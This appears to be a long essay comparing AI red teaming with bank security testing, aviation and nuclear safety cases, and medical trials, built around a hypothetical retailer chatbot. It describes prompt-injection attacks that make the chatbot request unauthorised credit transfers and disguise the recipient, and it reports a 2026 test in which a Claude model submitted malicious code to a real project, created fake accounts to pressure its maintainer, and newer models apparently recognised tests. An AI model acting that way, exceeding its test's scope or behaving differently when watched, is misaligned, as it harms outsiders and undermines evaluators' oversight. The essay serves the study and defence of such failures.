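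A central authority can also pass on what it learns. British regulators combine the findings from several tests, remove the firms' names and share the lessons with firms that did not take part. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* describes a case in AI that better coordination might have prevented. Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models, and OpenAI fixed the flaw, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

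Microsoft's red team works more like the testers who simulate attacks on a bank. By October 2024, it had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each attack in terms of the system, the person the team is imitating, the techniques, the weakness and the impact, which is much the same information as a bank scenario contains. In one operation, the team combined weaknesses in a model and the software around it to extract users' private data. Testing the model alone would probably not have revealed the full attack path.

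They also found that simple techniques often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. They cite a study of 100 fraudulent web pages that had apparently evaded an automated detector, mostly through easy tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo. A standard that rewarded technical sophistication could therefore make tests less realistic. A fixed list of attacks could also waste time, since some inputs that would mislead a large model may be too complex for a small one to process. Both findings support the banking approach of choosing attacks to suit the target.

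Some features of the banking model would be hard to copy. The EU does not let its most significant banks use their own staff as testers, whereas Microsoft's testers work for the company whose products they attack, although they leave the repairs to the product teams. The experience requirements would also be hard to meet. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a rule requiring five years of red teaming chatbots like it would exclude nearly everyone until late 2027. An AI standard could accept security experience for some roles and require evidence of recent AI work for others.

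### Keeping the test from doing harm

Testers who attack a live bank could crash its systems or destroy its data. Before an EU test starts, the control team has to assess the risks to the bank and to the wider financial system, and the authority can send the assessment back if it is inadequate. The head of the control team can suspend the test in an emergency. The EU rules forbid testers to:

- destroy equipment without permission
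- alter data or systems in an uncontrolled way
- deliberately interrupt a critical function
- attack systems outside the scope without permission
- disclose the results without permission

TIBER-EU contracts should also rule out blackmail, threats and bribery. After the test, the testers must remove any hidden access they created and securely delete the passwords they obtained.

These limits make the test less realistic. The Bank of England accepts that testers may have to stop once they are in a position to do serious damage, and that some attacks are not allowed at all. The bank being tested then has to infer what a real criminal would have done next. In the closing review, the testers say how much further they think they could have got with more time and resources.

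An AI red team has to protect its members too. Testers who try to make a model produce violent or abusive material may have to view a lot of it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends limiting their exposure and offering support afterwards.

The banks' rules rely on the attackers being people who can read a contract and face consequences for breaking it, but in some AI evaluations the attacker is the model. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the model's cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that no harm resulted. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting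 incident* (Anthropic, 2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

A human tester who did this during a bank test would have broken the rule against attacking systems outside the scope. But rules of engagement may do little to restrain a model. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Evaluators therefore can't rely on a model to stay within a limit just because it can explain why the limit exists. They need to enforce the limit themselves, for example by cutting off the internet or allowing connections only to the systems in the test.

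Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also described the situation as a test more often. The lower attack rate may be partly due to the models treating the replays as tests, so it is weak evidence that an evaluator could safely give them open internet access.

Turning off safeguards can be reasonable when evaluators want to know what a model can do, but it removes one barrier and makes the others more important. Weekly meetings may be enough to supervise a human team over three months, but a model can take many actions between meetings. A person or an automatic control therefore has to monitor the model's actions as they happen and be able to stop the test at once. The rules of engagement should also name the person who will warn any outsiders the test affects. In October 2026, US agencies published ten practices for incidents during training and evaluation,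 when a model may have no customers yet but can still affect outsiders.

The retailer could apply the same ideas on a smaller scale by connecting its chatbot to a copy of the order system, blocking messages to real customers and capping the total refunds the chatbot can issue during the test. If it later tested the live system, it would need a way to reverse changes to real orders and a manager who could shut the chatbot down at any hour.

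### Where AI differs from a bank

Some people reject the comparison because they think AI differs in kind from other software. They want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and reward schemes for finding them, and they worry that security practices would impose the wrong structure on a field still changing quickly. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* argues that attackers do not care whether a weakness belongs to the model or to the software around it. Parts that are safe individually can also be dangerous in combination. This answer is convincing for deliberate attacks, such as the thief trying to get an address from the retailer, but less so for harms that involve no attacker.

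Air Canada's customer was not an attacker, and a hiring tool can treat women unfairly even if all its users are honest. Imitating ordinary users, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do, addresses part of this problem. But most parts of a bank test serve no purpose in such cases, because there are no criminals to study and no defenders who must be kept unaware of the test. A flag does not help much either, because capturing it once proves only that something can happen, while bias is usually a pattern across many replies. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* suggests consulting psychologists and sociologists about harms to people and society. That would improve the choice of questions, but the company would still need another kind of test to find out how often the harm occurs.

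Even for deliberate attacks, a bank has better information than an AI developer. Criminals have long robbed banks, and an intelligence company can study the groups that attacked similar institutions. The developer of a new model may have no record of how people misuse it. Microsoft's team, for instance, connected a language model to speech software to build a working demonstration of an automated telephone scam and find out what criminals might do.

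The banking rules allow some such guesses, since one scenario in an EU test may involve an invented threat. The ECB also wants testers to combine the techniques of different attackers rather than just repeat old attacks. An AI standard could allow a larger share of invented scenarios, provided the report identified which ones were based on evidence. Otherwise, a developer could spend the whole test on invented threats and neglect the fraudsters already abusing its system. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* advises teams to base their attacker profiles on threat intelligence and records of how people use the system, and to update them often.

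The hardest attacker to profile is the AI system itself. The paper compares a model that acts against its developer's intentions to a dishonest employee, and CBEST testers already consider attacks by malicious insiders. In 2025 the paper said that such models appeared to pose very little risk. That view looks dated after the July 2026 incident, but the comparison is still useful because it leads testers to ask which permissions the model has, who checks its work and how quickly someone could remove its access.

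Repairs are another difficulty, because the banking process ends with a plan to fix each flaw, while many flaws in AI have no complete fix. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* says that researchers have spent more than ten years studying inputs that fool image classifiers, with little success in preventing them. It points out that ordinary computing has similar problems. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general cure, and the system that directs traffic across the internet is insecure but too entrenched to replace. In both cases engineers block the attacks they know about and add defences that make new ones harder to carry out.

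The paper proposes that red teams record a general weakness and each specific form of it separately. The retailer could not promise to eliminate prompt injection, but it could stop the chatbot from reading other customers' addresses while handling a delivery note. A remediation plan could mark the address problem as solved and keep prompt injection open, with an estimate of the remaining risk. This would work less well for a model that anyone can download, since the developer cannot repair copies people already have.

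The banks' timetable is also too slow for many AI products. A company might change its model several times during a year-long test, and each change could remove old weaknesses or introduce new ones. Some parts of the organisation change less often, such as the staff who watch for misuse, the help desk and the procedure for shutting a system down. The retailer could test these with a full simulated attack every three years, and run a shorter, documented set of tests whenever it changed the model.

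The retailer would still have to decide what to do before launch. A bank test takes place on systems that customers already use, so it can't reveal problems in a product before its release. The retailer could attack a private copy first, but the copy would have no real customers, and the retailer's security staff might not be watching it. The ECB calls its own tests "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments", and a test of a private copy would leave out even more.

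## Red teaming as evidence in a safety case, on the model of aviation and nuclear power

Aircraft makers have to show that a new type of plane is safe before launch, whereas a bank test leaves the question of safety until afterwards. No airline may carry passengers in the plane until a regulator has accepted the makers' evidence. Since the makers can't wait for prototypes to crash to learn what is unsafe, they start by listing what could go wrong. They then work out how bad each failure would be, add controls that make it unlikely enough, and collect evidence that the controls work. Some safety engineers want AI developers to do the same, with red teaming as one source of evidence among several.

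Their argument is most persuasive when a red team finds nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that this does not mean the risks are low, because flaws often escape testers, especially those with little access or money. The retailer's testers might fail to get another customer's address because there is no way to get it, or because nobody thought of the delivery notes, and their report could look the same either way. A list of dangers and controls lets a reader see which dangers nobody examined. It may also lead to better evidence than an attack would provide. If the chatbot's database account can open only the logged-in customer's record, an engineer can check that permission directly.

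A safety case puts this reasoning in writing. According to the UK AI Security Institute, it needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. *Safety cases at AISI* counts a red team's failure to break a safeguard as negative evidence and adds: "Trust in such negative evidence requires positive arguments that the search process is reliable." A developer would have to show, for instance, that the testers were skilled and had good reason to try hard.

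In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Heidy Khlaaf (2023) prefers the term stress testing for most of what AI companies call red teaming, to distinguish it from red teaming in the security sense. She worries that borrowed terms give "a false sense of assurance and safety" when the work lacks the rigour they imply.

Khlaaf also separates doing a job correctly from doing it safely. A self-driving car may have to move into the correct lane before a turn, but it could do so every time and still cause a pile-up. A separate safety requirement might forbid it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another driver to brake, speed up or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

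### How an aircraft earns its certificate

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each type of aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024) describes one acceptable way to show that an airliner's systems are safe, though a manufacturer may propose another.

The work begins with a *functional hazard assessment*, early in the design. Engineers list every function the aircraft and its systems must perform, such as slowing down on the runway, and ask what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. They also consider combinations of failures, because two that are minor alone may be catastrophic together. They give each *failure condition* a severity class, which determines how rare it has to be.

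| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million |
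| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The figure of one in a billion comes from the British authorities who certified Concorde. In the 1960s they estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faulty systems caused about a tenth of them. They decided that Concorde's systems should do better than that, which meant less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. To avoid having to add up every danger, they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

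10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

So the target is based on a rough estimate and a convenient round number. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record, and the agency tells manufacturers to use the numbers alongside engineering judgement.

The FAA does not allow a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. It counts several failures as one if the maker cannot show that they are independent. Two flight computers on the same power supply, for example, could fail together.

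Hidden failures need special attention because a backup may already be broken when it is needed. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) tightened the rules on them after accidents and incidents. Under the old rules, the agency could certify an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one more failure would together cause a disaster. Makers now have to eliminate such combinations where practical and limit the risk from the rest. If a backup could be broken unnoticed for one-thousandth of the time, the part it protects may fail only about once in a million hours, which keeps the chance of both failing together to about one in a billion per hour (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹).

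Makers calculate these probabilities, since no test programme could last long enough to measure them. For a pump or a valve, they can use records of how often similar parts fail. But software does not wear out. Its faults are there from the start, and engineers cannot always find them by exhaustive testing, because a complex system can be in more states than anyone can list. The FAA therefore accepts *development assurance*, a planned series of checks for mistakes in the requirements, the design and the finished product. The checks become stricter as the possible effect of a mistake becomes more serious.

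Several industry documents describe the checks. SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the aircraft and its systems, including validation of the requirements and verification of the design. Its companion, ARP4761A, explains the methods of safety analysis, and DO-178C covers software. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) describes the standard's five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Under the FAA's *AC 20-174* (2011), the maker proposes the levels in its certification plan and must justify them.

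Level A software has to meet 71 objectives and level D software 26. For 30 of the level A objectives, someone other than the author must check the work. Developers also need *traceability*, a record that links each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. Engineers can use this record to find untested requirements and code that matches no requirement.

Ground, flight and simulator tests then confirm what the analysis predicts. Feakins, Habli and Morgan write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". The resulting file contains much the same reasoning as a safety case, though American regulators do not usually call it one. NASA researchers working for the FAA wrote out the argument implied by DO-178C as an explicit assurance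 case.

### The nuclear safety case

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) notes that defence and car manufacturing later adopted it. The operator of a British nuclear plant writes the case, the regulator assesses it, and the operator keeps it up to date until the plant is dismantled. Such documents classify the parts of a plant by their importance to safety and compare the design in detail with the regulator's requirements, according to Verma and Williams (2025) in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*.

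Engineers start with faults such as a burst cooling pipe or a loss of electrical power. For each fault, they show which barriers would contain the radioactive material, including the fuel's metal casing, the reactor vessel and the containment building. They remove a hazard if they can. Otherwise they make it less likely or less harmful, and a named person accepts responsibility for the remaining risk.

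British operators must also reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means until any further precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth. An operator that already meets a numerical target must therefore still make a cheap improvement. If the retailer followed this rule, it would have to make a fix that took an afternoon and stopped address leaks altogether, even if the leak rate was already low.

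The timing of a safety case matters as much as its contents. Verma and Williams point out that the designers of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan settled the height of the sea wall and the position of the emergency generators before construction began. Both decisions made the 2011 accident worse. If testers had found the problem once the plant was running, fixing it would have been expensive. Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases have a similar flaw because they concentrate on the finished model. A developer worried that its model could help someone make chemical weapons could remove dangerous material from the training data, but only before training ends.

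Self-driving vehicles also have a safety-case standard, UL 4600, first published in 2020. It lists the topics a developer's case must cover but does not set a road test for the vehicle to pass.

### Where aviation and nuclear power use red teams

The FAA's calculations cover lightning, ice and birds, but its definition of an external event excludes sabotage. An average rate per flight hour means little for attacks, because a hijacker, unlike a bird, looks for the weakest part of an aircraft. Aviation and nuclear regulators handle attackers separately, and they use red teams for that work.

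In the United States, government testers pose as passengers and try to carry mock weapons through airport security. The General Accounting Office, which investigates government work for Congress, reported in 2000 that screeners had missed 13 per cent of dangerous test objects in 1978 and 20 per cent in 1987. It also found screeners did worse as the tests became more realistic. In 2015 ABC News reported that testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got through in 67 of 70 attempts.

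The department responded by replacing the acting head of the screening agency, retraining staff and re-examining the equipment. It did not close the airports or ground any aircraft. A failed test showed that one layer of protection was weak, but others remained, such as watch lists and locked cockpit doors. The tests could not show how many real passengers carry weapons, or whether an attacker who got past the screeners would succeed on board.

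The Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs *force-on-force exercises* at each US nuclear power plant at least once every three years. A mock attack team with laser-equipped weapons tries to reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor core, and the plant's guards try to stop it. The attackers imitate the *design basis threat*, an official description of the attack that a plant must be able to defeat. Unlike the defenders in a bank test, the guards know when the exercise will happen, partly because other guards have to protect the plant during it.

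If the attackers win, the operator has to correct the weakness promptly and provide temporary protection until it does. The exercise tests whether the guards, fences and plans are good enough. It doesn't test whether the pumps would survive an earthquake, which the engineering analysis covers, or whether the plant could withstand an attack larger than the design basis threat. The value of the exercise therefore depends heavily on who writes the description of that threat.

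### Bringing the method to AI

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) draws on aerospace, medicine and finance to propose a five-stage process for companies to audit their own AI systems. The main testing comes in the fourth stage. Before that, the auditors define the system's purpose, talk to the people who build it, collect its documents and begin a *failure modes and effects analysis*, which lists the ways the system could fail and the consequences. Raji and colleagues write that "Testing should be based on a risk prioritization" from that list. The testers try to provoke the listed failures, and the auditors then update the list with the results.

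They illustrate this with two hypothetical products. A photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile might fail customers who have autism or come from cultures where people smile less for photographs. The testers would try inputs designed to provoke such failures, and the company could retrain the model or let customers turn the feature off. A tool that screens reports of child abuse could miss a child in danger or cause a family to be separated needlessly. With stakes that high, the auditors might recommend cancelling the project.

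Khlaaf disagrees with Raji and colleagues about using failure modes and effects analysis. The method comes from hardware, where parts fail at random and at rates engineers can measure, whereas software fails because of its design. Analysing parts individually can also miss failures that arise when they interact. Raji and colleagues use the method mainly to decide what to test, so the lack of known failure rates matters little, but they can still miss failures caused by interactions. They also estimate the likelihood of a failure from how often it occurs in adversarial testing, which is a poor guide to ordinary use because the testers are trying to cause failures.

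Between December 2024 and June 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Safety Cases* page listed several worked examples and sketches. One sets out the argument that a model is too weak to add to the risk of cyberattacks. The institute observes that people already rely on this argument, without stating it, whenever they use a capability test to show that a system is safe. Writing the argument down makes it clear that it no longer holds when a more capable model arrives.

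For a model that could do serious harm, the developer needs evidence about its safeguards. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, by the AI Security Institute and its collaborators, describes a hypothetical case in which red teamers estimate how much effort a malicious user would need to get past the safeguards. The developer combines this estimate with the results of capability tests and assumptions about who might attack, and uses a mathematical model to calculate how far the extra effort would reduce misuse. It then compares the estimated risk with a limit set in advance. After release, it keeps testing or pays outsiders to report successful attacks, and it improves the safeguards or changes the deployment if the estimated risk becomes too high.

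This gives a red team result a definite role in a decision. The answer is no more reliable than the assumptions behind it, and a developer may know much more about how long its testers took than about how many criminals would give up after the same delay.

### A chatbot that can move money

Suppose the retailer lets customers keep credit in their accounts, and the chatbot can send up to $50 of it to another customer. The retailer wants to claim that the chatbot will not send a customer's credit without that customer's consent.

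The claim needs definitions before anyone can test it. The owner is the person who opened the account. Consent means the owner approved the amount and recipient on a separate confirmation page in the past five minutes. The claim covers one version of the chatbot and the payment service behind it. It does not cover help desk staff, who can also transfer credit and would need a separate safety case.

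The retailer then lists the hazards. A thief might log in with a stolen password or plant an instruction in text that the chatbot reads. The chatbot might mistake a question for an order, the confirmation page might mislead the owner, or an update might disable a control without anyone noticing.

The retailer's red team plants instructions in 300 trial conversations. In nine of them, the chatbot requests a transfer that the owner never asked for, and the payment service rejects all nine requests because they lack a confirmation. The table shows where this invented result fits.

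| Sub-claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The payment service rejects every transfer without a valid confirmation | Code review; tests with missing, expired and reused confirmations; the nine rejected requests | Tests cover only the current version |
| The chatbot cannot create or alter a confirmation | Check of its permissions; penetration test | The confirmation page copies the recipient's name from the chatbot |
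| The person who confirms is the owner | Login records and fraud reports | Nobody has studied couples who share a phone |
| The owner understands the confirmation page | Trial with 40 customers | No customer in the trial used a screen reader |
| The chatbot rarely requests a transfer that the owner did not ask for | Red team result, nine in 300; logs of ordinary conversations | All the attacks were in English, and nobody knows how often real attackers will try |
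| The controls keep working after launch | A daily test transfer that the service should reject | The supplier can change the model without notice |

The red team result weakens the sub-claim about unwanted requests, because a patient attacker could make the chatbot request a transfer within about an hour. It also supports confidence in the payment service, which rejected all nine unauthorised requests it received. The main claim could therefore be true even though the red team fooled the chatbot. It could also be false even if all 300 attempts had failed, since a thief with a stolen password and the owner's phone would not need to fool the chatbot. A manager who saw only the 3 per cent attack success rate could not tell whether the main claim was true.

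The most serious gap is that the chatbot supplies the recipient's name. A planted instruction could make it request a transfer to a thief and call the recipient "Returns department". The owner would see a plausible name and approve. The retailer thought it had two controls, the chatbot's refusal training and the owner's approval, but this one attack defeats both, and the FAA's rule would treat their loss as a single failure. Testers told to get around the confirmation page might miss the attack, because it works without getting around the page. The retailer can fix the gap by taking the name from the payment service's own records.

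### Objections and replies

Aircraft engineers can trace a line of code to a requirement, but nobody can do this for the billions of numbers inside a language model. Khlaaf acknowledges that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so she proposes narrowing the safety claim. Developers of self-driving cars already define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a car should work, such as motorways in clear weather. Khlaaf would set similar limits for other AI systems, covering their purpose, their users and the ways people can interact with them. She notes that aviation regulators approve particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general.

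This works well for the retailer, which knows what its chatbot is for. It is harder for the developer of a general-purpose model, whose customers choose the uses. Such a developer could make a case about one hazard at a time, as in the cyber example, and leave each customer to make the case for its own product. These cases would still not cover hazards that nobody had identified.

AI developers also lack reliable failure rates. In one example, Khlaaf rates the likelihood that a language model produces biased text as "occasional", which ranges from one in 1,000 to one in 10. She calls estimating such probabilities an open problem. Aviation offers a partial answer, because the FAA does not put a number on every risk. The agency considers it infeasible to calculate how often pilots will make mistakes, so manufacturers check that the crew would notice a warning and have time to act. Emergency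 evacuations can happen in too many ways for a useful calculation, so the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. A regulator could likewise require a confirmation page for payments without knowing how often chatbots fail.

But that answer depends on a barrier outside the model. The payment service is ordinary software, so the retailer can test it thoroughly, but Khlaaf warns that many methods engineers use to gain confidence in software, such as mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, do not carry over to models. If the danger is that a chatbot will encourage a distressed customer to harm himself, there may be no separate component to stop the words from reaching him. The safety case would then depend much more on its weakest evidence, which comes from red teaming and other tests of the model.

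Extreme harms are also hard to assess. Risk assessments usually combine likelihood and severity, and Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of human extinction would make the severity appear infinite. They suggest the British rule of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. That rule seems unlikely to solve the problem, since almost no precaution is grossly disproportionate to the survival of humanity. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of the time. Verma and Williams doubt that traditional safety cases can provide the certainty that nuclear plants would need from AI.

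The most damaging criticism of safety cases comes from military aviation, which had used them for years. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but the people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. When the contractor, BAE Systems, handed over its work, about 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and another 30 per cent were unclassified. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have been the best chance to find the design flaws behind the fire. Certification has also failed, as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed.

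An AI company under pressure to release a model could decide that the model is safe and then look for evidence, as the Nimrod team did. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence from the start of development, and that engineers keep a log of hazards to show which remain open. They share some of his worry about the cases written so far. In the published cyber example, they found a claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with test evidence but no argument connecting the two.

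A log would not have saved the Nimrod, because its open hazards were already on record. Someone also has to want to find flaws in the safety case. Haddon-Cave proposed the name "risk case" to encourage that attitude, though Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. The AI Security Institute suggests red teaming the safety case itself and searching for *countercases*, which are arguments that the system is unsafe. At the retailer, that would mean giving someone the table of sub-claims and a few days to try to prove it wrong, perhaps starting with where the confirmation page gets the recipient's name.

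## Red teaming as a controlled trial, on the model of medicine

The Nimrod safety case failed partly because the people who prepared it had already assumed that the aircraft was safe. Medical researchers who hope that a drug works face a similar temptation to assume that it does. Suppose a company measures 20 unrelated effects of a useless drug, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking like a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the company publishes only the effects that look like benefits, doctors may prescribe a drug that does nothing.

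Regulators and medical journals require researchers to state, before they see any results, their question, the outcome they will measure and how they will judge it. The researchers then compare people who receive the treatment with similar people who do not, and report everything they measured. Those who take medicine as their model think red team results should count only when testers have worked the same way.

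In the retailer's exercise B, 23 of 200 sessions contained a bad reply. Nobody set a limit beforehand, so a manager who wants to launch the chatbot can decide afterwards that 23 is acceptable. Nobody knows how the retailer's staff would have done with the same customers. The chatbot would be an improvement if staff would have given a bad reply in 40 sessions, but much worse if in only two.

A comparison matters even more when the worry is that a model will teach people something dangerous, because an answer that looks alarming may contain nothing that people couldn't find with a search engine. Researchers use the word *uplift* for how much better people do with the model than without it.

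### How medicine tests a treatment

Drug trials usually go through phases. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a phase 1 trial gives the drug to about 20 to 100 people to check its safety and find a dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and looks for signs that the drug works. Phase 3 tests it on 300 to 3,000 patients, normally against a placebo or an existing treatment. Phase 4 follows patients after the drug is on sale. Researchers can explore in the early phases, but by phase 3 they should have one main question and a fixed way to answer it.

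The patients who get the placebo or the older treatment are the *control group*. Researchers assign patients to groups at random, so that the groups differ only in their treatment and in luck. Where possible, researchers also *blind* the trial by hiding from patients, doctors and assessors who received what. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent deaths. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, but in 1989 a trial with a placebo group showed that patients on two of the drugs were more likely to die. Without the control group, doctors could have blamed those deaths on the heart disease.

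Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing a trial's main outcome after seeing the results. They enter the trial and its main outcome in a public register before the first patient joins, and since 2005 leading journals have refused to publish trials that skipped this step. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by one US institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when the main American register opened, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Treatments and patients also changed over those years, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

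The rules for the final report come from CONSORT, a checklist that medical editors and statisticians first issued in 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items. Authors must say where readers can find the registration, the protocol and the statistical plan. They must also report how they chose the number of participants, who was blinded, how many people dropped out, and any important changes after the trial began. For each planned outcome, they must give the size of the effect and its uncertainty, and they must list all harms in each group.

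A review covering 16,604 trials found that journals endorsing CONSORT published more complete reports on 25 of the 27 items it examined. Hopewell and colleagues point out that this does not prove the checklist caused the improvement, since better journals may be more likely to endorse it. They also warn against using CONSORT to grade a trial's quality, since a researcher can describe a poor design completely.

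### Devices and software

An AI system that advises doctors can fail because the doctors misunderstand it, so medical researchers have added guidelines for AI. One of these, DECIDE-AI, covers the first small studies in which clinicians use such a system with real patients. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* reports that 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups helped write it, and that it focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, how people use the system, and preparation for larger trials. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* describes a version with 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. Under one item, researchers report who the intended users are and where the system fits in the patient's care.

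Two further guidelines cover the later stages. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, SPIRIT-AI covers the plan for a trial of an AI system, and CONSORT-AI covers the report, which should include an analysis of the system's errors. A red team testing the retailer's chatbot could follow the whole sequence, starting with a few customers under close supervision.

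Makers of medical devices also follow ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management. They list the ways people will use a device, including foreseeable misuse, and estimate how likely and how severe each resulting harm would be. They must decide beforehand which risks are acceptable. To reduce the others, they first try to change the design, then to add protection such as an alarm, and finally to warn the user. By that ordering, a notice under the chat window saying that the chatbot can make mistakes is the retailer's weakest control.

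Before sale, the maker tests whether people can use the finished device safely. The FDA recommends testing at least 15 people from each user group, in realistic conditions and with no more training than real users would get. Observers watch them perform the tasks in which an error could cause serious harm.

Software creates a further difficulty because its makers keep changing it. In 2022 the US Congress let the FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result the test must show. The maker can then make those changes without applying again.

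Manufacturers must also report problems after sale. In the United States, they normally have 30 days to tell the FDA that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and five working days if the danger calls for urgent action. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would probably hurt someone if it happened again. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) argues that mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports provide information more steadily in medicine and aviation than private incentives would.

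| Medical practice | Equivalent in red teaming | What the retailer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Prospective registration | A dated record of the threat model, outcome and threshold | State before testing that more than one leaked address in 1,000 attempts is a failure |
| Control group | The same task with and without the model | Give the 200 customers' questions to human staff as well |
| Blinded assessment | Graders who do not know where an answer came from | Strip out names and greetings, then mix the two sets of replies |
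| CONSORT report | Every planned outcome, and every change of plan | List the attacks that failed and those nobody had time to try |
| Usability validation | Intended users try the riskiest tasks on the finished product | Watch 15 customers who use screen readers confirm a payment |
| Change control plan | A re-test and pass mark for each expected kind of update | Repeat the address attacks whenever the supplier changes the model |
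| Adverse-event reports | A deadline for reporting failures in real use | Report each leaked address, and add the method to the next test |

### Red teaming medical chatbots

Some medical red teams already use parts of this method. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025), 80 clinicians, students and technical staff looked for failures in ChatGPT. Working in teams, they wrote 376 prompts based on clinical cases and put them to three versions of the model. After OpenAI released GPT-4o, the researchers ran the same prompts on it. Six reviewers with medical training re-examined the answers for danger to patients, breaches of privacy, false statements and bias.

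They judged 303 of the 1,504 answers (20.1 per cent) inappropriate, and about half of those contained false statements. For a patient whose last period began on September 1, GPT-3.5 gave a due date of November 30, about six months too early. The rate of inappropriate answers was 25.8 per cent for GPT-3.5, 16.5 per cent for GPT-4, 17.8 per cent for GPT-4 with internet access and 20.4 per cent for GPT-4o.

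These averages don't show how results changed on individual prompts. GPT-3.5 answered 279 of the prompts acceptably, but 81 of those (29 per cent) drew an inappropriate answer from at least one newer version. A hospital that tested GPT-3.5 and then upgraded could therefore have met failures on prompts that had passed its tests. But each version answered each prompt only once, so some of the 81 may be due to chance. Testers would have to put each prompt to each version several times to find out how many.

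As in any adversarial test, the 20.1 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often a doctor will get a bad answer. It is also not a comparison between a doctor using ChatGPT and a doctor working alone.

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) automated the attack in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*. They gave models questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and kept 100 that each model had answered correctly. An attacking program then had up to five turns to make the model change its answer. It could use six tools, such as adding a distracting story or a physically impossible measurement. The median model changed 94 per cent of its correct answers, and even the most resistant, OpenAI's o4-mini, changed 69 per cent. On a set of 192 open-ended cases, attacks on the six best models succeeded 76 per cent of the time on average.

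The researchers did not let the attacking program improvise, so every model faced the same six kinds of attack. This makes the test easier to repeat, but it also prevents the program from discovering other kinds. The score also mixes several effects. Every attack told the model that more than one option could be correct, and that statement alone had lowered the median exam score from 86 to 80 per cent. Adding a control arm, with the same question asked five times without any attack, would show how many answers change anyway.

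### Measuring whether a model helps people do harm

Uplift studies are the form of red teaming closest to a medical trial. Before releasing a model, Amazon tested whether it would help people with little training plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, which had 527 participants. One group wrote plans using only ordinary internet search. Another had the model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plans with it on the second, so the researchers could separate help with writing a plan from help with improving one.

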